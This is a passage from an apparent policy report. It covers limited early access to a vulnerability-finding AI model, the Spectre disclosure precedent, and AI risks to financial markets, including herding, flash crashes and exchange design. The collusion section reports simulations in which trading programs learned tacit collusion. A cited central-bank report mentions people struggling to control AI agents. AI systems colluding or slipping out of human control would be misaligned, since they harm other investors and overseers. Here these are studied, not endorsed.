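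Shared repairs don't help with software that only one organisation uses. Suppose a bank in a country without partners runs a common operating system and database, along with its own payment program. Outsiders can repair the first two, but they can't see the payment program, so the bank needs access to a capable model or help from someone trustworthy who has it. A country's tax or hospital-records software can have the same problem if hardly anyone abroad uses it.

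Old systems are even harder to fix because the company that made them may have closed, and a factory or water plant may have to shut down while engineers install an update. Access to a model can then help the owner find a vulnerability but not fix it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic brought in 11 firms to help protect industrial systems.

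A small organisation may have nobody to read the results. It gains most when its suppliers fix their products and install the updates automatically, as often happens with browsers and phones. A local clinic probably benefits more if the maker of its appointment software has access to a gated model than if the clinic itself does.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The technology industry had given a select few advance notice of a serious danger before, in the case of Spectre and Meltdown. These flaws in processor design could let one program read another's data, such as passwords. They affected most modern computers, and in a data centre they could expose one customer's data to another.

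Google's security researchers told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. Over the following months, a small group of large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, prepared fixes in secret. They planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason. The companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January, 216 days after Google first reported them to the chip designers.

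The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told the US government. American officials learned of them from the news. Intel later told members of Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The report raised worries that the Chinese government could have heard early through Chinese firms, although no evidence emerged that it had.

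Smaller cloud companies such as Joyent had to start work on repairs that their largest competitors had been preparing for months. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, also learned of the flaws only when the public did. Despite its long head start, Intel had to ask customers on 22 January to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

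No large attack using these flaws is known, so the excluded companies seem to have suffered mainly from hurried work and worried customers. The flaws were also difficult to exploit, so the lack of a known attack doesn't prove that secrecy was necessary.

The 2017 list followed Intel's business relationships more closely than the public interest. It included a commercial customer but left out a government that had to protect its own computers. Widening Glasswing is riskier than widening that list, because Glasswing's members have a tool that can keep finding new flaws, including in other people's software. Being left out also does more harm for the same reason. Joyent missed news of one set of flaws, whereas an organisation outside Glasswing went without a way to look for its own.

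### What the outsiders got in 2026

Other outsiders had concerns besides the banks that asked about JPMorgan's advantage. Governments allied with the United States found mostly American corporations on the April list, as Leicht describes, and financial regulators in several countries began reviewing the risks.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access in the 2 June expansion, 56 days after the first partners and about 87 days before GLM-5.3 was due to become downloadable. Ten days later the US directive cut foreign users off from the newer Mythos 5, though perhaps not from Mythos Preview. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, so its access helps European companies only if it can pass on warnings or persuade maintainers to act.

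It is harder to tell which foreign banks got in, because Anthropic's June announcement gives the new members' industries but not their names and doesn't mention banks or financial supervisors. A bank outside the programme could apply to OpenAI's broader scheme from April. Anthropic's Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security from 21 August, one week before the planned release of GLM-5.3's downloadable version. Applications for direct access opened on 6 October, more than five weeks after that release.

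A bank that relied on Anthropic alone got almost no head start in securing its private code. It still benefited from repairs to the shared software it used. It could also have scanned its code with public models from April onwards, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. So the loss was smaller than the dates alone suggest, though it may have been larger for subtle flaws that only the strongest models find.

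For bank supervisors, access to findings may matter more than access to the model. A supervisor wants to know whether a weakness in one bank also exists in others. It could learn this from the banks' own reports if the banks had a capable model and were required to share the results.

### Incumbents and governments

The main objection to a short list is that it protects companies that are already powerful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the shares of seven security firms fell by 5% to 11% after news of Mythos leaked in March. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the partners Anthropic named in April. The other five may have been among the partners it did not name. A customer choosing between these firms had a reason to prefer one with access to the model.

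Such a list may reflect favouritism, but a developer that wanted to protect as many people as possible would also start with Microsoft and Apple, because large companies make most of the software that everyone depends on. The argument is weaker for JPMorgan, whose private systems serve its own customers. A failure at a very large bank could still harm many others, but the same is true of large banks in London or Tokyo.

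According to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. The company used this argument to promote its own downloadable model. Attackers can download the model too, and a small team usually takes longer to repair its systems than an attacker needs to exploit them.

The objection about governments is partly separate, because a government can get early access whether the list is short or long. Leicht points out that the US National Security Agency, which both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, would like to know which flaws a new model can find. It could exploit those flaws before anyone fixes them. Under the June executive order, the government can get up to 30 days of early access, which would allow this, although there is no public evidence that the agency has done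 it.

Keeping a flaw secret becomes riskier for a government as AI improves, because others are more likely to find it. If they have a 3% chance of finding it each month, the secret has a 69% chance of lasting a year. At 10% a month, that falls to 28%. The government's own citizens remain exposed while the flaw is kept secret. The trend that led Anthropic to shorten its deadlines therefore weakens the case for hoarding flaws too, though an agency that needs a flaw for only a few weeks may not care.

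The reply to both objections is that simultaneous release favours attackers, who don't have to wait for users to install anything. That is a good argument for some head start, but it doesn't justify a particular list of recipients or a delay that continues after attackers have a good substitute. It is also a weaker argument against giving outsiders the model's findings about their own code, which Anthropic did for maintainers from the start and for Enterprise customers in August.

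### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the share of computers that had the important fixes when GLM-5.3 became available. Software makers often know which versions their customers run and could publish that share without naming anyone. If it was 90%, the head start protected most users. If it was 30%, the programme mainly helped partners protect their own systems, and the complaint about incumbents would be much stronger.

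Researchers could also run GLM-5.3 on old versions of the repaired programs and measure what share of the flaws it finds. If the share is high, attackers would soon have found the flaws too, so early repair prevented real danger. Otherwise, many of the flaws might have stayed hidden for longer, and publishing the fixes exposed users who were slow to install them for less benefit.

Attack records provide a more direct test. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was exaggerated, but successful early repair could also explain the low number. A better test would compare similar organisations inside and outside the programme, counting break-ins through flaws that a Mythos-class model can find, before and after GLM-5.3's release.

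Testing the suspicion about governments requires knowing who learned of each flaw and when. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the company for withholding details, but publishing an unfixed flaw would put users at risk. Anthropic's ledger partly solves this. For each finding, it lists a hash, a code calculated from the details that doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check them later. An independent auditor could compare those entries with records of when officials and maintainers each learned of a flaw. However, the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records, and it can't include flaws that an agency found itself with early access and never reported.

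## Effects on the stability of financial markets

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered to end the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In a survey the following month, more than 80% of American financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main reason for the fall. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and co-authors, cites the survey and checks that belief against records of who had traded in S&P 500 futures.

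### The Flash Crash step by step

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official account on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Investors had been nervous all day about the European economy. By mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) in *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 pm a fund manager, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect shares it owned against a fall, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. It used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the firm could instead have arranged a single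 block sale or managed the trade itself.

CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the selling at first. But high-frequency firms rarely hold many contracts for long, and they were soon selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency firms then traded the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 200,000, the program would sell 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. Near the lowest point, high-frequency firms traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

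At 2:45:28, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points in about half a second, a loss of nearly $640 on each contract. The spread, a quarter of a point for most of that hour, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. These figures come from Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), chairman of CME, which runs the futures exchange. The exchange's computers then halted trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's program kept selling for several more minutes. The lack of buyers seems to have mattered more than the amount for sale.

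By then the selling had spread to individual shares, because arbitrage traders sold shares in New York as the futures fell in Chicago. Many market makers had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, and those systems now stopped. WatersTechnology reported that brokers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges. Some of the orders met only stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post not expecting to trade at them, and shares traded for less than a penny and for as much as $100,000.

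### What fast traders caused and what they amplified

Kirilenko and co-authors conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These firms traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, with high volume and small holdings, which is good evidence that they didn't set out to push the market down. But their normal way of trading offers little protection against a large, lasting imbalance between sellers and buyers, because a firm that always sells within minutes can't absorb one.

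The large order that acted as the trigger came from an ordinary investor using a crude program. It made up less than 9% of trading while it ran, but the program was designed to aim for 9% of volume, so its share would have been about the same whether or not it did damage. The same seller's previous order of this kind is a better comparison. According to the official account, the seller took more than five hours over the first 75,000 contracts on that occasion, using people as well as programs that took account of price and time.

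Fast traders amplified the fall by raising the volume the program reacted to, selling the contracts they had just bought, and pulling out of individual shares. The official account supports all three, but no one can measure how much smaller the fall would have been without them.

One day is also a narrow basis for judging high-frequency traders. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) examines sudden large moves in many American shares. When a single share moved, high-frequency traders usually traded against the move, which dampened it. When several shares moved at once, they took more offers from the order book than they supplied. They seldom seem to have started such moves. The difference makes sense if each firm limits its total risk. A firm that can afford to lose $1 million can risk $100,000 on a falling share. If 50 shares fall together, the same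 position in each would put $5 million at risk, so the firm has to stop buying or start selling.

Fast traders made markets more stable under small shocks but less stable under large ones. AI could do the same, in which case average volatility would appear to improve until a large shock occurred.

### When only a few have the best model

A trader who suspects that the other side has a better model may refuse to trade or ask for a better price. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out in the 1980s how this fear widens the spread. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $10.10 or $9.90, and 5% of traders have a model that can tell which. The others buy and sell at random. Someone who wants to buy is then slightly more likely to know that the share is worth $10.10, so a market maker who sells at $10.00 loses money on average. To break even it must charge a half-spread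 of

h = a × J,

where a is the informed fraction of traders and J is the 10 cents by which the share may differ from $10.00. At 5%, h is half a cent. At 20% it is 2 cents.

Suppose half of the uninformed traders now find trading too expensive and leave. The informed fraction rises from a fifth to a third and the half-spread rises to 3.3 cents, which may drive out still more traders. The order book becomes thinner, so a large sale moves the price further than before.

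Observed events support this mechanism when the advantage is speed. Trading between Chicago and New York became cheaper when storms removed the fastest firms' lead. For AI, the mechanism is still a theoretical argument. The head starts of 2026 were long enough for the mechanism to matter, and some large banks had Mythos Preview, but nobody appears to have measured whether their trading partners became more cautious. In share trading, those partners might not have known when they were dealing with a bank that had the model.

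The effect could be weaker if market makers are among the firms with the better model, because they can use it to keep their own quotes accurate and charge less. It could also be weaker if several informed traders compete away their advantage, as they did with the Michigan consumer index, where prices settled sooner when a dozen clients got the figure early.

### When everyone has the same model

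After general release, market makers can use the model too, so they no longer need to fear losing money to customers who know more only because they have access to it. The danger then is that many traders reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

Suppose 100 funds each sell $10 million of shares on one day in ten. If they decide independently, they sell $100 million a day on average and more than $200 million on less than one day in a thousand. If they all follow the same model, they sell nothing on nine days and $1 billion on the tenth. The average is the same, but a market that can absorb $300 million at short notice would easily handle the independent sales and break down when all the funds sell at once.

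The total on a selling day therefore depends on what share of the funds follow the model. If a fifth follow it and the rest decide independently, the total averages $280 million, which this market can absorb. If half follow it, the average is $550 million.

Funds that sell together because they use the same model can do harm if the model is wrong, or if falling prices force funds that trade with borrowed money to sell even more. If the model has correctly identified bad news, the price should fall, and it is better for later buyers that it falls quickly. Two funds that use the same model may also trade differently, because they give it different data and instructions, or because one invests for a day and the other for ten years.

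Wider access to frontier AI gives traders the same information, which removes their fear of being outmatched but can also make them sell at the same time. Access to several independently built models would reduce this risk, since traders could be equally well equipped without making the same mistakes. However, models trained on similar data may still share mistakes, even if different companies built them.

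### What simulated traders do

Researchers have begun to test how alike AI traders are, so far mostly in simulated markets. Hansen (2025) and Lee (2026) repeated an experiment that economists had run with finance professionals. Each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what others have traded and then decides whether to trade. Herding means ignoring one's own hint to follow the others. Language models herded less than people did and relied mainly on their own hints. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, as a trading firm probably would, the models could be led to herd when that was the best strategy.

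*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders traded closer to an asset's underlying value than people did and did not produce large price bubbles. Their written strategies also varied less than people's. Agents that agree on what a share is worth are unlikely to inflate a bubble, but if something lowers their shared estimate, few will want to buy when the rest want to sell.

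These experiments mostly test imitation. Two funds that never look at each other's trades can still sell together because the same model has misread the same announcement, and a test of herding would count them as independent. *Project Logos* (2026) should come closer to testing for this kind of shared error. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The three institutions plan to compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for what makes them act alike and see whether they amplify stress. The project started in June 2026 and was still under way when the BIS announced it, so it cannot answer these questions yet.

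### Trading programs that learn to collude

Traders who act alike can also harm markets in calm periods. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits.

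Traders can make more money by holding back than by competing. In a simple example, two traders know that a share is worth 10 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares either of them buys raise the price for both by a cent. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and makes $111. If each buys only 2,500, both make $125. The price then rises by 5 cents instead of 6.7, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth. But either trader could make $141 by buying 3,750 shares while the other still bought 2,500, so they will keep holding back only if something discourages them from buying more.

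Dou and co-authors found two ways in which collusion between trading programs lasted. In some markets, the programs learned to treat a large price move as a sign that a rival had traded too much, and to punish the rival by trading aggressively themselves. In others, random price changes made an aggressive strategy lose money a few times, and the programs abandoned it before trying it often enough to learn that it was usually profitable. When all the programs share this flaw, they all trade less aggressively, without needing to model each other's behavior.

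The first route to collusion is usually easier to sustain in a small group, so restricting a good trading model to a few firms could encourage it. The second makes shared software a problem even when no strategy is involved. Both results come from simulations of learning programs much simpler than a frontier model. The simulations show that collusion can arise without an agreement, which makes it hard to address under laws that require proof of one, but they don't show how common it is on real exchanges.

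### How regulators see the risk

When the International Monetary Fund asked market participants about generative AI in 2024, herding was among the risks they named most often, according to Hansen. Lee distinguishes herding from other possible causes of similar trading, including reliance on the same model, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) raised in 2024. In June 2026 the FSB, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, proposed 12 practices for institutions that use AI, the last two of which cover cyber, technology and supplier risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). Practices for individual institutions can reduce a bank's dependence on one supplier. They are less suited to preventing similar trading, because even if every bank chooses a good model and tests it properly, there is still a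 danger if many of them choose the same one.

On 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a speech on 30 June, she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). But AI agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, and she asked whether markets need a "kill switch" that limits or stops trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

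The five-second trading halt during the 2010 flash crash is the closest test of switching off AI agents to stop a sell-off. The halt worked because buyers were ready to return once their systems and staff had caught up. If AI agents were the main buyers, switching them off would stop their selling but also remove most of the buyers.

The Bank of England's concern had grown by 26 November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI as deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and suppliers, and mentioned recent incidents in which people had struggled to control individual agents and groups of agents. The Bank was most urgently worried about cyber and operational risk. Regulators can already count the suppliers that firms have in common, but the claim about agents trading alike is still a warning about what could happen.

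Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures total 168%, so companies used at least 1.68 suppliers on average. This is more variety than in a market with one dominant model, but the survey counts every kind of use, and a company may rely on a single model for trading.

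British firms have also come to depend more on AI from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports these results from the survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). High-materiality systems are those that matter most to a firm.

| Share of reported AI systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From outside suppliers, all systems | 33% | 39% |
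| From outside suppliers, high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Rated high-materiality | 16% | 7% |

Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77% for those they had built. Limited knowledge of outside systems matters for the risk that firms behave alike, as well as for reliability. Two banks may buy trading tools from different vendors without knowing that both vendors use the same frontier model, and a regulator who counts vendors would overestimate the variety of models in use.

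The British Treasury has named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the software company Oracle, as critical suppliers to finance, which puts all four under direct oversight. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

### Losing a model overnight

Concentration also makes markets vulnerable to a supplier shutting down a model, because every firm that depends on it has to react at once. A market maker could switch to a weaker model, trade without one or stop quoting prices. Suppose five market makers each offer 1,000 shares and four of them use the same model. If those four stop quoting when the model goes offline, the number of shares on offer falls from 5,000 to 1,000, even though nothing has happened to the company whose shares they trade.

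The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government order can cause this kind of shock with almost no warning. It provides much less evidence about how much damage such a shock would do. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for many of them to build anything important around it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, also stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted when it advised clients to review their business continuity plans.

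No bank or trading firm seems to have said publicly what it did during the 19 days. The loudest protest came from about 100 security specialists, who asked the government to lift the suspension, arguing that it disarmed defenders (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The warnings about finance concerned future suspensions. Nadia Kadhim of the European research group Aithos told CX Today, in *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, that banks and other essential services could lose American systems without notice or a right to appeal. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya made a similar argument about all customers outside the United States. If an order barred only foreign firms, London banks could lose a model that their New York competitors kept, and would again fear being outmatched while also dealing with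 the outage.

Past interruptions give some idea of the size of the effect. When ChatGPT failed for a couple of hours in 2023, trading in American shares fell but markets kept working. Spreads on Italian shares widened during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Both times, people used the tool mainly to read and analyse. If AI agents place the orders themselves, a failure would stop trades as well as research.

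A backup model helps stabilise markets only if trading firms don't all rely on the same one. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it passed requests that triggered its new safeguards to Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). This keeps a customer's service running, but if most trading firms fell back on one older model during an outage, they would act more alike just when the market was under strain.

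The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption, and is preparing a separate exercise in which several cyber incidents happen at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Both plans focus on cyber incidents, so they may not cover a government ordering a developer to switch off a model that is working properly.

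## Batch auctions, speed bumps and equal-access rules on exchanges

A trading halt limits the damage once prices have started to collapse, but exchanges can also change the rules that make a lead of a few microseconds worth paying for. The trading race depends on the exchange processing messages one at a time, so Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and then fill them together at one price.

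### How a batch auction works

The exchange's computer repeats the same five steps all day:

1. For a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, it accepts new orders, changes and cancellations without showing them to anyone.
2. For each possible price, it adds up how many shares buyers would take and how many sellers would supply.
3. It picks the price at which the most shares can trade.
4. It fills the matching orders, all at that price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, it shares out the trades, for instance in proportion to order size, and ignores which order arrived first during the interval.
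5. It publishes the price, the number of shares traded and the orders left over, and starts again.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example of a batch auction with prices in Taiwan dollars. Buyers want 20 shares at up to 10.00 and another 50 at up to 9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and another 50 at 10.01. The auction fills 20 shares at 10.00, and the exchange then shows the remaining 30 shares for sale at 10.00 and 50 wanted at 9.99.

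Suppose a market maker has offered 1,000 shares at $100.00 when news raises their value to $100.10. In an order book, the fastest buyer pays $100.00 a share and makes $100. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel the offer before the interval ends. If it doesn't, the buyers who saw the news have to outbid one another, because arriving first no longer helps. They bid the price up to $100.10, so the market maker sells the shares at their new value and loses nothing.

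Speed still helps when news arrives just before the deadline, because a fast firm may get its order in when a slower one can't. If the fast firm's lead is δ and the interval is τ, and news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the lead matters only in a fraction

δ / τ

of cases. A lead of 100 microseconds in a 100-millisecond batch counts one time in 1,000. If that lead earned a firm $1 million a year in an order book, where it counts every time, it would earn about $1,000 in the batch auction. The three milliseconds that the Spread Networks cable saved would still count three times in 100, so the interval has to be long compared with the leads that firms can buy.

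### Choosing the interval

A long interval has drawbacks too, because investors must wait until the auction closes to learn whether their order will trade and at what price. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, cite two estimates of the best compromise, about half a second and a couple of auctions per second. With a half-second interval, a lead of 100 microseconds would matter once in 5,000 times.

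The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used batch auctions until 2020, cut its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market worked better overall after the cuts. This agrees with the estimates, by which even five seconds is about ten times too long. However, it provides no evidence about intervals below five seconds.

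Critics also object that firms would race to the deadline. The formula accounts for this if news comes at random times. But if a government published a monthly statistic at exactly 10:00:00 and a batch closed a few microseconds later, the fastest firm's lead would matter every month. The exchange could prevent this by randomizing the closing time.

### When only one firm has seen the news

The bidding in the example works only if at least two buyers know about the news. A firm that knows it is alone can bid $100.00 and keep the whole 10 cents. Haas and Zoican (2016), in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, built a model of this problem, in which each fast firm needs some time to learn the news. The chance that a firm learns it before the auction closes is

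p = τ / (τ + d),

where τ is the average interval and d is the firm's average delay in learning.

Suppose three firms could pick off an outdated quote. If the interval is nine times as long as the delay, each firm's chance p of learning the news in time is 0.9, and only one firm does so in 3% of the cases where any do. If the interval is a ninth as long as the delay, p is 0.1 and that share rises to 90%. Very short intervals can therefore restore the single-firm advantage that batching was meant to remove. In this model, faster trading helps investors because more firms learn the news in time and compete on price.

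Haas and Zoican concluded that batch auctions could widen spreads unless the interval was very short or very long. One reason was that, with nothing to gain from being first in the queue, too many firms would offer shares, so each would sell less and need a wider spread. A later version, *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2016), is more favourable to batch auctions. It still finds that very frequent auctions can leave only one firm knowing the news, but also that batching reduces fast traders' profits from information compared with continuous trading.

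How much this matters depends on the kind of news. The fastest firms in the London data needed about 29 microseconds to respond to a message, so with a 100-millisecond interval p would be above 0.999 for a price change that any computer can read. But if a company filing takes minutes to interpret, one firm may understand it many auctions before the others, and batching does little to stop that firm from profiting.

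### When some investors know more than others

Batching can also raise costs when some investors have private information, according to Eibelshäuser and Smetak. In an order book, a market maker sees one purchase before it has to price the next. In a batch, it must quote prices before it knows how many people want to buy, and that number is a clue to what the share is worth.

Suppose each buy order suggests that a share is worth one cent more, and one or two orders arrive with equal probability. A seller with two shares would break even by asking 1 cent above the old value for one and 2 cents above it for the other. But the seller can ask 1.5 cents above the old value for the first share. If one order arrives, the seller makes half a cent. If two arrive, both shares sell at 2 cents above the old value and the seller breaks even.

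Undercutting the seller loses money on average, so the seller keeps its markup. A rival that offered a share at 1.4 cents would make 0.4 cents if one order arrived. If two arrived, the two cheapest offers would fill at 1.5 cents while the shares were worth 2, and the rival would lose half a cent.

Eibelshäuser and Smetak find that when trading is busy and much of it comes from informed investors, these markups can cost investors more than sniping does in an order book. They propose letting traders submit offers that depend on how many more shares people want to buy than to sell. In their model this eliminates the markup, so the objection applies more to the simple form of the batch auction than to batching in general.

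### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

On 23 March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and wanted participants to see information before trades as well as after. Some traders worried about the timing, because the pandemic sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks.

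Taiwan's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading let everyone trade faster, so it tests the case for batching by showing what happens when batching is removed. Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwanese shares with similar South Korean ones. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared them with Hong Kong shares and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm that makes markets on continuous exchanges, so it has an interest in the answer.

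| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
| Period | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Down by 550 million to 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled across the five best prices |
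| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The two studies measured the shares on offer at different depths, and Citadel Securities found the improvement mainly beyond the best price. Citadel Securities also adjusted for Hong Kong by subtracting its percentage change from Taiwan's. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, a gap of 15 percentage points, but Taiwan's volume was only about 8% higher than if it had grown like Hong Kong's. That is close to the other study's 5.8%. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility from 18% to 16%. The studies still disagree about whether volatility rose or fell, although one measured two-minute price changes and the other measured the range between a day's highest and lowest prices.

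The disagreement about costs is harder to reconcile. Batch auctions have no quoted spread, so both studies had to estimate one. Indriawan and colleagues used the best unfilled orders after each auction, while Citadel Securities used short-term volatility as a stand-in. Citadel Securities reports a saving equivalent to narrowing the spread by 0.08 to 0.2 basis points. Indriawan and colleagues report an increase of about 1.1 basis points, at least five times as large.

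Indriawan and colleagues also split trading costs into two parts. Market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose from 4.7 to 8.4 basis points. The rest of the spread, which covers their other costs and their profit, fell from 17.7 to 15.1 basis points, perhaps because they no longer had to hold unwanted shares until the next auction. After the adjustment for South Korea, the losses rose by 36% and the rest of the spread fell by 11%. Applied to the starting figures, these changes would roughly cancel out, but a separate estimate found that total costs rose by 5.1%. The increase in market makers' losses is therefore better established than the increase in what investors pay.

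Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite Riccò and Wang's study of the switch, which also found lower spreads under batch auctions. Indriawan and colleagues found no net change in costs for the least traded third of the shares they studied. None of these studies tests the intervals economists recommend, because Taiwan's auctions lasted ten times as long as the half-second estimate. Shorter auctions might still protect against sniping while letting market makers adjust their holdings sooner.

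### Europe's periodic auctions

Several European exchanges run auctions lasting less than a second alongside ordinary order books, so the auctions slow only the traders who choose to use them. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that these periodic auctions handled about 1.5% of European share trading in January 2019, with roughly 70% of that in auctions run by the exchange operator Cboe. They also cite Ibikunle and Zhang, who found that auction trading in British shares increased when latency arbitrage did, which suggests that slower traders use the auctions to avoid it.

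It is hard to tell how much money the auctions save, because traders choose where to send each order. If cautious investors move to the auctions, costs there may be low because of who trades, and costs in the order book may rise because the remaining traders are more aggressive. Indriawan and colleagues expected the same difficulty in the United States, where Cboe got permission in March 2021 to run periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, alongside its order book.

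Batch auctions' small share of European trading gives some support to another objection, that trading will stay on continuous exchanges, or return to them, unless every exchange switches. But low use does not mean that investors would be worse off if all exchanges held auctions, because traders who want to act immediately have reason to prefer a continuous order book when both are available.

### Speed bumps and who they slow

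A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay that an exchange adds to some or all messages. If it delays every message equally, it does not change who wins the race, because the snipers' orders and the market maker's cancellation still arrive in the same sequence.

The American exchange IEX delays everyone's orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a long coil of fibre, but it reprices certain orders without delay. Suppose an investor on IEX has asked to buy at the midpoint between the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices fall, a sniper rushes to sell to the investor at the old midpoint, but IEX lowers the investor's price while the sniper's order is still in the coil. IEX does not update ordinary offers at a fixed price, which is why Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, count it among the designs that address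 only part of latency arbitrage.

A one-sided delay protects ordinary offers as well. The exchange holds up orders that would trade against a standing offer but lets the offer's owner cancel immediately. A market maker that reacts within the delay then avoids being sniped, no matter how many rivals it has.

But market makers can also use the delay to avoid trading with ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund tries to buy 5,000 shares by sending an order for 1,000 to each of five exchanges. Four of them fill the orders at once. On the fifth, which has a one-sided delay, market makers see the other trades and raise their prices before the fund's order arrives. The fund was not trading on news, yet it pays more for its last 1,000 shares or fails to get them.

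| Exchange | What it delayed | What happened to costs |
|---|---|---|
| TSX Alpha, Toronto, from 2015 | Most incoming orders, by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds, but not large orders that only add to the book | Disputed |
| IEX, from 2016 | Everyone's orders, by 350 microseconds, but not the exchange's own price updates | No sign of an increase across the market |
| Chicago Stock Exchange, proposed in 2017 | Orders that would trade against standing offers | Never introduced |
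| Cboe's EDGA exchange, proposed in 2019 | Orders that would trade against standing offers, by up to 4 milliseconds | Never introduced |

Haoming Chen and co-authors found that market makers on Toronto's Alpha exchange did avoid bad trades, but that those trades moved to other Canadian exchanges and raised costs across the market. Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied the same change and found no effect on market-wide costs. Alpha also changed its fees at the time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, obtained the more favourable result for IEX by using the fact that shares began trading on the new exchange in stages.

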